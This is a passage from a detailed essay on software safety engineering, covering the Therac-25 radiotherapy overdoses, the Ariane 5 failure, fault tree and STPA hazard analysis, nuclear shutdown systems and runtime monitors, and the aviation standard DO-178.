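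While the machine waited for the operator, a set-up routine ran several hundred times. It used a variable to signal whether another task should check the turntable, and that task skipped the check if the variable was zero. The routine added 1 to the variable on every pass, although the programmer could have had it store a 1 each time instead. The variable was a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it went back to zero and the program skipped the check.

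The operator gave the command at exactly that moment. The beam came on at full energy with no target in its path and no magnets to spread it, and it struck the patient after scattering off the mirror. AECL corrected the error by storing a fixed number on each pass instead of adding 1.

Investigators never established which faults caused the first three overdoses. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the second Yakima accident. Leveson and Turner consider a software error the likely explanation for Hamilton, because the machine's behavior and the injuries were similar in both accidents.

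### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same bug. Whenever a new class of students began using the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. Borger worked out that beginners made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Certain sequences of corrections triggered the bug that had killed two people in Texas, and this blew the fuses.

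On the Therac-20, the independent circuits kept the beam off in that condition, so the fault was only a nuisance to users, who had no reason to suspect the software. Borger's discovery concerns only the Tyler fault, and Leveson and Turner do not report that anyone found the Yakima counter in the Therac-20.

### Failing to learn from the first accidents

Tim Still, the physicist at the hospital in Marietta, asked nearly the right question after the first overdose. He called AECL to ask whether the Therac-25 could operate in electron mode without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him this was impossible. AECL later said that nobody had reported the accident to the company until it received the patient's lawsuit in March 1986, although it conceded that Still had asked "some rather odd questions".

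AECL's engineers could not reproduce the Hamilton accident. They suspected that one of the turntable switches had failed briefly, and found that a single bad signal could make the computer register the wrong turntable position. They redesigned the switch system to tolerate one such error. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Yet it admitted in its final report to the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

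That number probably did harm. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the hospital staff looked for an innocent explanation, and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that they had not suspected the machine because AECL had just made it so much safer. When they wrote to AECL, it sent back two pages of reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury, and said there had apparently been no similar cases. At Tyler, AECL's engineers again said that an overdose was impossible and, according to Hager, that they knew of no other overdoses. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found none. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and the second patient received his fatal dose four days later.

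In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended that AECL fit a separate sensor to report the turntable's position independently of the computer. In November, Canada's radiation protection bureau asked for the same thing, and also asked that certain dose malfunctions suspend treatment so that the operator could not just press P to continue. AECL did neither at the time, but it reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three.

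AECL also relied on the machine's record. At a meeting of hospitals that used the Therac-25, the quality assurance manager said the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When questioned, he said he meant "2,700 hours of use". Even if there had been no failures in that time, the formula for failure-free running would give 95 percent confidence only that the software failed less than once in about 900 hours. Nobody had recorded what the operators were doing in those hours, so there was no way to tell how often they had edited a prescription quickly.

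### What the regulators demanded

AECL had only had to show the FDA that the Therac-25 was substantially equivalent to a machine already on the market, not get the kind of approval a new drug needs. The law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. The US government's audit office later estimated that the FDA learned of fewer than 1 percent of the deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical equipment in hospitals. The FDA first heard about Tyler from the Texas health department.

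AECL's first remedy was to write to hospitals, telling them to pull the cap off the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger, and that its tone was not urgent enough. On 2 May 1986 the agency declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it.

The first plan, in June 1986, had six items, including a fix for the Tyler bug and a new circuit to shut off the beam, independently of the software, after a single pulse that was too strong. The FDA agreed with the plan's direction but asked for descriptions of the software and a test plan. AECL replied that "no single test plan and report exists", because it had tested the hardware and software separately and together over many years.

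The first revision, in November, added a test plan and twelve software changes. The FDA further demanded that malfunctions in measuring the dose suspend treatment, that messages be meaningful to the operator, and that AECL test rigorously after every future change to the program. AECL accepted the first two demands in a second revision just before Christmas.

The second Yakima accident came less than four weeks later. AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented it, but nobody had yet installed them. The FDA's demands for documents were reasonable, and AECL was slow to meet them, but meanwhile hospitals kept treating patients with the unmodified machine. In February 1987, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment, and the halt lasted until August.

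By then, the FDA was also looking at bugs that had not yet hurt anyone, and it knew of two. Some editing keys could start the beam if the operator pressed them at the wrong moment, and the program could replace a very low dose with a different value without notice. The head of the FDA's radiological products division wrote that he was "not convinced that there are not other software glitches" that could cause serious injury. The agency demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable.

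AECL's third revision, in March 1987, covered both accidents. FDA reviewers noticed that it described some signals in the new turntable circuit the wrong way round. That month AECL, the hospitals and the regulators met and agreed on a list of changes in one day. The hospitals also asked for an independent evaluation of the software. AECL's representative said that two outside experts had reviewed it, but he could not name them.

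The fourth revision followed in May, and the FDA approved it on condition that AECL supply test results and an independent safety analysis. One set of results seemed to show that the Tyler repair did not work, but AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. The safety analysis found four more potentially hazardous parts of the machine, and AECL issued a fifth and final revision in July.

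The final plan included the independent shut-off circuit, a sensor that showed operators the turntable's exact position, and an interlock to keep the beam from reaching full X-ray operation unless the target and filter were in place. It listed more than twenty further software changes. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote afterwards that nobody could be absolutely certain of having found every software problem, but he was confident that the added safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

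### From one case to general rules

Leveson and Turner worked from FDA memos, letters and sworn testimony. They describe these at the start as publicly available, but a note at the end says that many were not. They could not examine AECL's development process or interview the programmer. Even so, they drew general rules from the case:

- **Overconfidence.** Engineers should not remove hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe. An investigator should consider software early, instead of waiting until every other explanation has failed.
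- **Reuse.** Code that was safe in one machine may be dangerous in another, because safety belongs to the whole system. Rewriting the program may be safer than adapting it.
- **Messages and controls.** Operators cannot catch errors unless the machine gives them some means of detecting them. Making a machine quicker to use can make it more dangerous, as the return key did.
- **Documentation.** Developers should write specifications and test plans from the beginning, test the parts as well as the whole, and build in records of what the program did.
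- **Independent checks.** Manufacturers should follow up every report of a possible accident and tell their customers about it. Leveson and Turner also quote a Canadian medical physicist's suggestion that an independent panel should analyse each new type of accelerator before hospitals use it.

The argument for requiring records also applies to other machines. If an accelerator fires with its turntable in the wrong place, the switch may have sent a false signal, the program may have given a wrong command, or the motor may have failed briefly. Without a record of what happened inside the computer, an investigator cannot tell which of these occurred and can always blame a temporary hardware fault, as AECL did at Hamilton.

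Some of these rules have stronger support than others. A single well-studied case can disprove a general belief, and this one disproved several, including the belief that repairing the latest bug makes a machine safe. It cannot show how common such accidents are or how many of them each rule would prevent. Leveson and Turner say that the facts support hypotheses engineers already held and suggest others that need evaluation. Leveson had published papers on software safety before anyone explained the Tyler accidents. The case is also unusual because programmers' mistakes caused the overdoses, while most accidents involving computers come from wrong requirements.

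### Ariane 5

One such accident came three years after the paper, on 4 June 1996, when Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. It carried no crew. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, a case study in system engineering, puts the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or $370 million, and the delay at a year.

Ariane 5 had two navigation units with identical hardware and software, one active and one in reserve. Their software was almost the same as on Ariane 4 and, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), included a function that Ariane 5 did not need. On Ariane 4, the units kept aligning themselves for some time after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different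 launch sequence, but the engineers kept the function, apparently because they did not want to alter software that worked.

One of its calculations produced a number related to the rocket's sideways motion. The program converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can hold nothing above 32,767. This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39* reproduces the inquiry's finding that the number was too large to fit. The engineers had earlier identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin. Nobody seems to have checked that reasoning against the new rocket's planned path.

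Even then, the rocket could have survived the error. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error because its designers were thinking of random hardware failures, where a healthy spare can take over. But the spare was running the same program on the same motion data, so it failed too, and the rocket lost its guidance. The Board thought the units could have kept supplying their best estimates instead of shutting down.

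The Board found that a test feeding the navigation unit simulated signals for the new path would have exposed the fault. No one ran such a test, partly because the partners had agreed to leave the path out of the unit's requirements. Engineers replaced the real units with software models in the simulations of the whole flight.

The Ariane project was far better documented than the Therac-25, and the Board praised the completeness of its records. But the volume of documents effectively hid the decision about the three variables from outside reviewers. Documentation therefore gives less protection than the Therac-25 case might suggest, unless someone checks the assumptions recorded in it. The Board wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct, whereas the Ariane team had assumed the opposite.

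### Thirty years later

In her 2017 review, Leveson went through the causes of the Therac-25 accidents and found that most persisted. Engineers were still replacing hardware protection with software and trusting old code in new systems. Companies still wrote specifications after writing the program. She had recently reviewed control screens that let an operator turn off an alarm without showing the next operator that it was off.

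Radiotherapy machines continued to overdose patients. Leveson cites a 2010 New York Times series and says many more accidents followed. In some, operators could not see or react to error messages, and investigators then blamed the operators.

She also says that in every software accident she had studied, someone had used a calculation of risk to argue that the accident could not happen. This is a strong warning against trusting such calculations, but it does not show how often they mislead, because she looked only at systems that had had accidents. For the same reason, the review is a weak test of progress. It does not give the rate of overdoses per treatment, then or now, and hospitals may have made radiotherapy safer overall while repeating some of the old mistakes. Her examples do show that the lessons had not been adopted everywhere.

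The accidents clearly led to the redesign of the Therac-25 and the warning about the Therac-20, but their role in other changes is less certain. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine had set up a group on computers in radiotherapy in 1979, before the first overdose, and the accidents intensified its work. Leveson and Turner report that the FDA later improved its reporting system and extended its guidelines to software, and that a 1990 change in the law required hospitals to report incidents too. Congress had by then heard about the failure to report problems with medical devices in general, so the Therac-25 accidents were at most one reason for that law. By 2017, Leveson considered the FDA's regulation of medical software weak, with more emphasis on reporting accelerator accidents than on preventing them.

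The Therac-25's connection with IEC 62304, today's main international standard, is looser still. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the standard in 2006, almost twenty years after the last overdose. A speaker in Jama Software's *Webinar Recap IEC 62304 Edition 2* says it was meant to meet regulators' expectations of standardised guidance on software development. That purpose may well reflect lessons from the Therac-25, but it does not establish a direct influence.

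Much of the standard covers what AECL neglected. Developers have to plan the work, write down requirements, test the parts and the whole, and control changes. They must also investigate reported problems, tell the people affected and look for trends, which would have meant connecting the accident in Marietta with the one in Hamilton. When they classify software by the harm it could do, they have to assume that it will fail, so they cannot lower the class by claiming that failure is very unlikely.

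However, IEC (2006) states in its summary that the standard does not cover validation or final release of the device, even if the device consists entirely of software. Manufacturers therefore need other rules to decide whether a machine like the Therac-25 should have a hardware interlock. Leveson criticizes nearly all software safety standards for concentrating on whether programmers have implemented the requirements and doing too little to find out which requirements safety depends on.

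The edition of IEC 62304 in force in 2026 is still the 2006 text, as amended in 2015. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, based its April correction on that version. The committee withdrew one attempt at a second edition around the end of 2021. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a newer draft, which would replace the three safety classes with two levels of rigour and extend the standard to health software that is not part of a medical device. That draft drew almost 1,500 comments, according to the Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected another draft within weeks and publication perhaps in 2029, though the official forecast was October 2028.

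The institute calls IEC 62304 its favourite standard but thinks the requirements chapter is muddled. It reports that even some large companies write their software requirements twice, once for auditors and once for developers.

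## Hazard analysis and backup protection taken from older engineering

AECL learned what was wrong with the Therac-25 from its accidents. Twenty years earlier, engineers working on nuclear missiles had concluded that they could not wait for accidents to learn what was wrong, and had developed methods for finding possible accidents before a system was built. Software engineers later adapted those methods. They also borrowed from reactors and chemical plants the practice of putting a simple protective device alongside a complicated controller, so that a mistake in the controller would not necessarily hurt anyone.

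### Missiles with no pilot to blame

The US Air Force was used to learning from crashes. It lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 and blamed most of the accidents on pilots, as Leveson (2003) recounts in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*. The usual method, which engineers called fly-fix-fly, was to find the cause of a crash, correct it, and go on flying. This works well for airliners because their basic design changes slowly, so a correction to one type usually applies to the next.

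The Atlas F was an unpiloted missile, and within 18 months of the 71 missiles entering service, four had blown up in their silos during tests. In one silo, the elevator's designers had chosen counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it. Nobody had considered that the crew would have to lower it still fuelled after a test. The drive held until the last five feet, then the missile fell and exploded, widening the silo from 40 feet to about 100. Other launches failed because someone had fitted a gyroscope or an electrical plug the wrong way round. Fixing everything the investigators found would have cost so much that the Air Force retired Atlas F and hurried its replacement, Minuteman, into service.

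On these early missiles, each engineer was responsible for the safety of his own part, but many of the problems were in the interfaces between parts. The Air Force responded in 1962 with its first specification for what it called system safety, and Minuteman became the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. The Defense Department extended the requirement to all its development contracts in 1966 and issued a standard, MIL-STD-882, in June 1969. NASA set up a similar programme after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967.

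In system safety, engineers list the hazards before there is a detailed design, then work out what could cause each one. Starting early matters because 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety are made before detailed design, according to Leveson's *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013), though that range comes from a 1980 textbook. Leveson also points out that an engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench but has to know what the valve is connected to before judging whether it is safe.

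Revision E of MIL-STD-882, from 2012, is in force in 2026, with a change that the Department of Defense issued as *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. Revision F will follow only if the group recommends it and the department's standardization council approves.

Under revision E, engineers rate a hardware hazard by combining the severity of the harm with its probability. For software, they replace probability with a judgment of how much control the program has. A program that can cause a catastrophe before anyone has time to step in gets the most scrutiny, including analysis of the code itself. A program that only supplies information to an operator gets less. Engineers therefore don't have to invent a failure rate for software. The resulting grade determines how thoroughly they look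 for mistakes, but it doesn't estimate how many remain.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works down to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. Ericson (1999) credits the idea to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who around 1961 were studying how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident. Boeing then applied the method to the whole missile.

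Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, revised in mid-1963, called for seven contractors to draw fault trees for their own equipment and for one of them to join the trees together. The analysts had to calculate the probability of an unwanted launch, find the failures that contributed too much to it, and recommend changes. In the plan's example, the top event is a launch that gets at least as far as opening the silo and igniting the first stage. A false command that starts the launch sequence, random failures that have the same effect as its steps, or a combination of the two can cause this event.

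The ground rules were narrower than the purpose of the analysis. Analysts were to assume that failures happen at random, and to start from a system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated". An analyst who followed this strictly could not have included a reversed plug in the tree, although that fault had already spoiled Atlas launches. Taking the design as given would also have excluded software faults, since they are all design faults.

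The branches of a fault tree meet at gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if every event below it happens, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the events below, provided they are independent. The event above an OR gate happens if any event below it does, and when the probabilities are small the analyst can add them.

Here is a small fault tree for a radiotherapy machine with two beams, like the Therac-25. The top event is that the beam reaches a patient at X-ray current with nothing in place to spread or absorb it. The top event occurs only if all three events in the left column happen, so they meet at an AND gate. Each of the three has an OR gate beneath it.

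| All of these must happen | Any one of these is enough |
|---|---|
| The current is at the X-ray level but the turntable is not in the X-ray position | The program sets the wrong current or moves the turntable to the wrong place; the turntable sticks; the operator has left it in the mirror position |
| The program lets the beam come on | The program skips its position check or gets it wrong; the position switches send a false signal |
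| Nothing else stops the beam | The independent interlock fails; the machine has no independent interlock |

Suppose, hypothetically, that each of the three events in the left column happens once in 1,000 treatments. If they are independent, the overdose would happen once in a billion treatments. The Therac-25 had no independent interlock against this hazard, so the third event was certain, and the overdose would happen once in a million treatments.

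Even that is too optimistic, because the first two rows both depend on the program. A single mistake could make it set the wrong current and also fail to detect the error, and the overdose might then happen as often as once in 1,000 treatments. At Tyler, the program left the beam at its X-ray settings with the turntable in the electron position and did not compare the two, so multiplying the first two rows was not valid there.

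An interlock that works without the computer fails for different reasons, so its one in 1,000 still counts. The tree therefore leads to a safety requirement: the beam must be unable to exceed the electron-treatment current unless a switch wired directly into the beam's power supply shows that the target and filter are in place. It also leads to a weaker requirement for the software, which should compare the turntable's measured position with the beam setting just before switching on. (An electron beam that the magnets fail to spread is a separate hazard, and needs its own tree.)

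### The Therac-25 tree of 1983

AECL drew a fault tree for the Therac-25 in March 1983, more than two years before the first overdose. According to the passage Leveson and Turner quote, the analysis assumed that testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It also assumed that software does not degrade through wear or copying, and that errors in running the program come from faulty components or from random disturbances such as alpha particles and electrical noise.

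The second assumption, that software does not wear out, is true but doesn't help, because a design fault can cause a failure without any wear. The third amounts to saying that a computer in working order will do the right thing.

The tree did contain boxes for the computer. "Computer selects wrong energy" had a probability of 10^-11, and "Computer selects wrong mode" had 4 × 10^-9. AECL justified neither number in its report. If the first was an hourly rate, it meant about one error in eleven million years of operation. The assumptions suggest that the boxes covered only hardware failures inside the computer, but a reader who saw only the tree might well think that someone had analysed the software and found it nearly perfect.

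After the accidents, AECL commissioned a better analysis, which used a generic rate of 10^-4 per hour for software events. If both figures are hourly rates, that is ten million times the figure for selecting the wrong energy. AECL based the generic rate on the software's past performance. Leveson and Turner object that using one rate for every kind of software error is like using one rate for everything that can go wrong with a car, but they agree with AECL's analysts that the fault tree was useful for showing which combinations of failures could cause harm.

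Two other decisions in the later analysis were sounder than the number. The analysts treated any combination of software faults as one event, and they did not count on software to stop a hazard that software had started. This addressed the problem in the tree above, where the program appeared twice. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code for the most dangerous functions. For beam scanning and energy selection, he found no path through the code that would cause a malfunction, but the code was too complicated, and his time too short, for him to have much confidence in that finding. AECL added interlocks independent of the computer for both functions, which it could do without knowing how likely the software was to fail.

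### Fault trees inside the program

In 1983, the same year as AECL's first fault tree, Nancy Leveson and Peter Harvey published a method for extending a fault tree into a program's code. In software fault tree analysis, the analyst assumes the program has done something dangerous and works backwards, statement by statement, to find what must have been true beforehand. If those conditions cannot occur, the code cannot cause the hazard by that route. Otherwise, the analyst has found either a fault or a condition the program should check for.

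NASA's introduction to the technique gives the example of a program in which the hazard is outputting a number Z greater than 100. Just before the output, a loop adds 10 to Z and subtracts 1 from B for as long as B is greater than X. Working back through the loop, the programmer finds that it adds 10(B − X) to Z, so the hazard can occur if Z + 10(B − X) is greater than 100 when the loop begins. The programmer can put a check for that condition in front of the loop. Without the check, starting values of 20 for Z, 12 for B and 3 for X would produce an output of 110.

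The second Yakima overdose shows both the strength of the method and how it can fail. Working back from the beam coming on with the turntable out of place, an analyst would reach the check that the program skipped whenever its counter was zero, and would then have to work out how the counter could become zero. Because the program only ever adds 1 to it, an analyst who pictures an ordinary number would conclude that it couldn't, and would miss the fault: the counter is a single byte, which goes back to zero after 255. The Tyler fault would be harder still to find, because another task could change the shared data between any two statements, and the analyst would have to consider every order in which that might happen.

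NASA reports two trials on real programs. Analysts applied the technique to about 1,200 lines of code for a spacecraft called FIREWHEEL after extensive testing, and discovered that an unforeseen environmental condition could have led to the loss of the craft. They found no errors in three work-months on the shutdown software of a Canadian nuclear plant, about 6,000 lines, but added checks that made the program more robust. Both cases went well, but NASA warns that the cost probably grows faster than the program does, and that the result depends on the analyst, who decides which hazards to pursue and when to stop.

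### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A fault tree encourages the analyst to look for things that fail, but Leveson's 2003 white paper describes an accident at a chemical plant in England in which nothing failed. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of water that cooled it. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the program should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, just after the program had added catalyst and just as it was starting to increase the cooling water, a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The program sounded the alarm and froze the controls, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

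The engineers could have prevented this by having the program open the water valve before the catalyst valve. They needed to know that the sequence of events was possible, which they could not have learned from each component's failure rate.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is Leveson's method for finding such sequences. It rests on an accident model that Leveson (2004) proposed partly because single accidents had become too costly for engineers to go on depending on them for lessons. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, each of which gives commands to something and receives information back. A controller may be a program, a person or an organisation. For each command, the analyst asks in what circumstances it would be unsafe, using four prompts. This is how they apply to the command "beam on" in the radiotherapy machine:

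| Prompt | When "beam on" is unsafe |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | Not a cause of overdose, since treatment does not begin |
| It gives the command in the wrong circumstances | The current is set for X-rays and the turntable is in the electron or mirror position |
| It gives the command too early or too late | The operator is still editing, or the turntable is still moving |
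| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The beam stays on after the patient has received the prescribed dose |

The analyst turns each unsafe entry in the table into a requirement, then asks why a controller might still give the unsafe command. One common reason is that the controller's model of the situation is wrong. The Therac-25 program, for example, treated typing as finished if the cursor had ever reached the bottom line. An analyst who had written "the operator is still editing" in the table would naturally ask next how the program detects this.

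STPA also treats the operator as a controller, and one of her commands is to press the P key to proceed. Pressing it is unsafe if the patient has already had an overdose, but the operator at Tyler pressed it because the screen showed an underdose. When the dose reading cannot be trusted, the machine must therefore not display it as an underdose or let anyone proceed with one key. An analyst could include this hazard in a fault tree, but one who builds the tree from component failures has no reason to think of it. Still, Canada's radiation protection bureau had asked AECL to restrict the P key before the Tyler accidents, without using STPA.

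Fixed lists of prompts are older than STPA. Chemical engineers use one in hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), where a team goes along each pipe in a plant and asks what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow or flow in the wrong direction.

### Does one method find more than another?

Direct comparisons of the methods are few and rather weak. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner published a controlled experiment in which 21 students analysed a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They used STPA, fault trees, or failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts take the components one at a time and work out what happens if each fails. Those using STPA identified more kinds of software safety requirement but took longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

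In a 2019 study, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars. The results were broadly similar, but FMEA found more hazards caused by component failures and STPA found more caused by software errors. This is roughly what one would expect, given what each method has analysts look for.

Results from students and a single car system may not hold for experienced safety engineers or other systems. More seriously, both studies only counted what the analysts wrote down. Nobody has a complete list of the hazards to score the answers against, or knows whether the additional items would have prevented an accident. The evidence is good enough to justify using a method like STPA alongside fault trees when software is in control, but it does not show that systems analysed with STPA have fewer accidents.

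### Protection that does not depend on the program

A list of hazards is useful only if someone acts on it. The most reliable remedy is to remove the hazard, as a hospital does if it buys a machine that produces only electrons at low current. If that is impossible, designers can limit what the software can do. A hardware interlock does this most directly, because it blocks one dangerous combination without any information about the treatment, the patient or the prescription.

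Interlocks and other protective equipment bring hazards of their own. Rushby's example is an automatic system that puts out fires in an aircraft's cargo hold. Engineers must consider both whether it will work when there is a fire and what it might do to the aircraft when there isn't one. He notes that a function that acts wrongly, or acts when it isn't wanted, is often more dangerous than one that stops working.

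Nuclear engineers gave the reactor a separate shutdown system, with its own sensors and its own means of stopping the reaction. For an accident to happen, something must disturb the reactor, and both the shutdown system and the physical barriers must fail. Engineers could multiply the probabilities of these events with some confidence while the layers worked on different physical principles. Leveson writes that replacing physical devices with software undermined the assumption that the layers would fail independently, and that this slowed the adoption of computers in nuclear plants.

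### Darlington

The Canadian shutdown software in NASA's example was for the Darlington station, east of Toronto. Each reactor there has two shutdown systems, one that drops rods into the core and one that injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Both rely on computers to determine when to shut the reactor down. According to Leveson and Turner, the company that made the Therac-25 also wrote this software, but in a different division.

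Ontario Hydro, which owned the station, had tested the programs at length. Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, did not accept that the testing was enough, and hired David Parnas as a consultant. The dispute was partly about what the code should be checked against. If requirements are vague, two careful readers can disagree about whether a program meets them without either being wrong.

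Parnas and his colleagues had the engineers rewrite the requirements as tables, which divide the possible inputs into cases and give the correct output for each. Suppose a reactor must shut down if a pump's pressure is low, but only when power is at 10 percent or more. The table for this rule needs one entry for power below 10 percent and another for power at or above it. A reader can check that the entries cover every value and that no two overlap. The table also shows the boundary between the cases, where Parnas had warned that software fails without notice.

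A second group, working from the code alone, wrote tables of what the program did. A third group compared the two sets and had to account for every difference, and a fourth audited the work. The separation mattered because someone who has just read the requirements tends to see them in the code.

According to NASA, the fault trees took three work-months and the full verification took 30 work-years, which comes to about 200 lines of code per person per year. This comparison makes the fault trees look more efficient than they were, because they covered only whether the program could cause certain hazards, while the inspection covered everything the program was supposed to do. The regulator licensed the station in 1990, on condition that Ontario Hydro later replace the software with a version that would be easier to check and maintain. The inspectors had established only that the existing version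 was acceptable, and they would have had to repeat much of their work after any substantial change.

### Sizewell B

The protection software at Sizewell B in England was about seventeen times as long as Darlington's, so inspecting it at the same rate would have taken some 500 work-years. The British experts had settled on a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 demands for the software, and a simpler hard-wired system backed up the computers.

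A hard-wired backup contributes most against common disturbances, so designers can keep it simple by having it deal only with those. If a disturbance happens once a year and the computer system fails on one demand in 1,000, the computer will fail to deal with that disturbance about once in 1,000 years. If the backup also fails on one demand in 1,000, and independently of the computer, both will fail together about once in a million years. When a disturbance happens only once in 1,000 years, the computer alone will fail to deal with it about once in a million years.

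Multiplying the failure probabilities again assumes that the systems fail independently. This is more plausible for a program with a hard-wired backup than for several programs voting on the answer, because a wiring fault and a programming mistake have little in common. Darlington's two systems were less clearly independent, because both relied on software. Even a hard-wired backup may fail together with the program if the safety analysis missed some kind of disturbance, since nobody will have designed either system to recognise it.

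### Monitors that take over

A shutdown system responds when the whole plant is in trouble, whereas a runtime monitor checks a complex controller while it runs and replaces its commands if they become dangerous. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general form of runtime monitoring in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A sophisticated controller runs the system until it nears the limit of what a simple, well-understood controller could recover from, and then the simple controller takes over. Sha's practical example was the Boeing 777, which had new control software for normal flight and a second controller that used the control laws of the older 747.

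As a train approaches the end of the line, a program may choose its speed by any method, to save power or keep to the timetable. The monitor needs only the speed, the distance left and the braking rate. At speed v and braking rate a, the train needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 30 metres per second, braking at 1 metre per second every second, that is 450 metres. If the brakes take a second to respond, the train travels another 30 metres before it starts to slow. The monitor must therefore apply the brakes when 480 metres remain, regardless of the program's commands.

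An engineer can verify that monitor completely without checking most of the main program. But safety then depends on a few facts, such as how quickly the train can brake. If wet rails halve the assumed braking rate, the train needs 930 metres to stop, and the monitor will act far too late. If the engineer assumes wet rails every day, the monitor will often brake unnecessarily, which the operating company will question.

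### What the methods cannot supply

All of these methods require someone to think of the hazard first. According to NASA's guide, nobody can determine every hazard of a complex system in advance. Experience can also lead analysts to search too narrowly. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit, a loss of more than 1.2 billion dollars including the launcher. Leveson reports that the risk analysis had considered only problems from earlier launches. It had rated the preparation of a software constant, which was one of the things that went wrong, as low risk because it had never caused trouble before.

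The Therac-25 is not an example of this limit. Tim Still, the physicist at Marietta, asked AECL about an unspread beam in the same month as the first overdose. AECL's fault tree included the computer selecting the wrong energy, but AECL assigned that event the wrong probability.

Protective devices also need a safe state to put the system into. A radiotherapy machine can switch off its beam, which only delays the patient's treatment. A train can stop, and a reactor can shut down, though the reactor must then be cooled for a long time. An airliner in flight has no comparable safe state. A monitor can hand control to a simpler program, but some program has to keep moving the control surfaces until the aircraft lands.

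Aircraft engineers use hazard analysis and add backups where it shows they are needed. But as Rushby explains, they divide the aircraft into systems and smaller systems until they reach components, such as software, whose internal workings they don't analyse for safety. They write requirements for the software and then demand evidence that the program meets them.

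## How the aviation standard DO-178 works

DO-178, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, sets out the evidence that aviation authorities will accept for an aircraft's software. Developers must show that the program meets its requirements, and they must show this more thoroughly where a failure would be worse. They do not have to demonstrate a failure rate, because testing cannot establish one low enough for flight control.

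The FAA does not require DO-178 by law but accepts it as "a means, but not the only means" of getting software approved. In Europe, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), also treats the current version as an acceptable means. A developer who uses the standard should satisfy every objective that applies to the software. An objective is a result that the developer has to show, for example that the source code complies with the requirements.

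The number of objectives depends on the software level, from A to E, which is based on the worst failure condition the software could cause or contribute to. Rushby gives the counts for the 1992 version, DO-178B. The counts for the current version, DO-178C, come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | Of the DO-178C objectives, how many need an independent check |
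|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DO-178B set only one more objective for Level A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, than for Level B, which covers hazardous failures. Yet the tolerable rate for a catastrophic condition is a hundred times lower than for a hazardous one. The limits are rates of failure, while the objectives are all about correctness, which Rushby calls a conundrum. The two are plausibly connected, because more checking makes it more likely that no dangerous mistake is left, but DO-178 contains no calculation of how much safety the extra work at each level adds.

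### From methods to objectives

RTCA in the United States and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, jointly publish the standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-12. Their committees include aircraft makers, suppliers and certification authorities. By law, the public can attend the meetings.

The first version of DO-178 came out in 1982, when airliners were changing from dials and mechanical linkages to digital systems and the authorities had no consistent way to approve software. The standard required developers to document their work and produce evidence that the software was correct. According to a June 2026 history by Rapita Systems, people interpreted the standard inconsistently, and it did not distinguish clearly enough between critical and less critical systems. DO-178A followed in 1985 and matched the amount of work to the criticality of the software.

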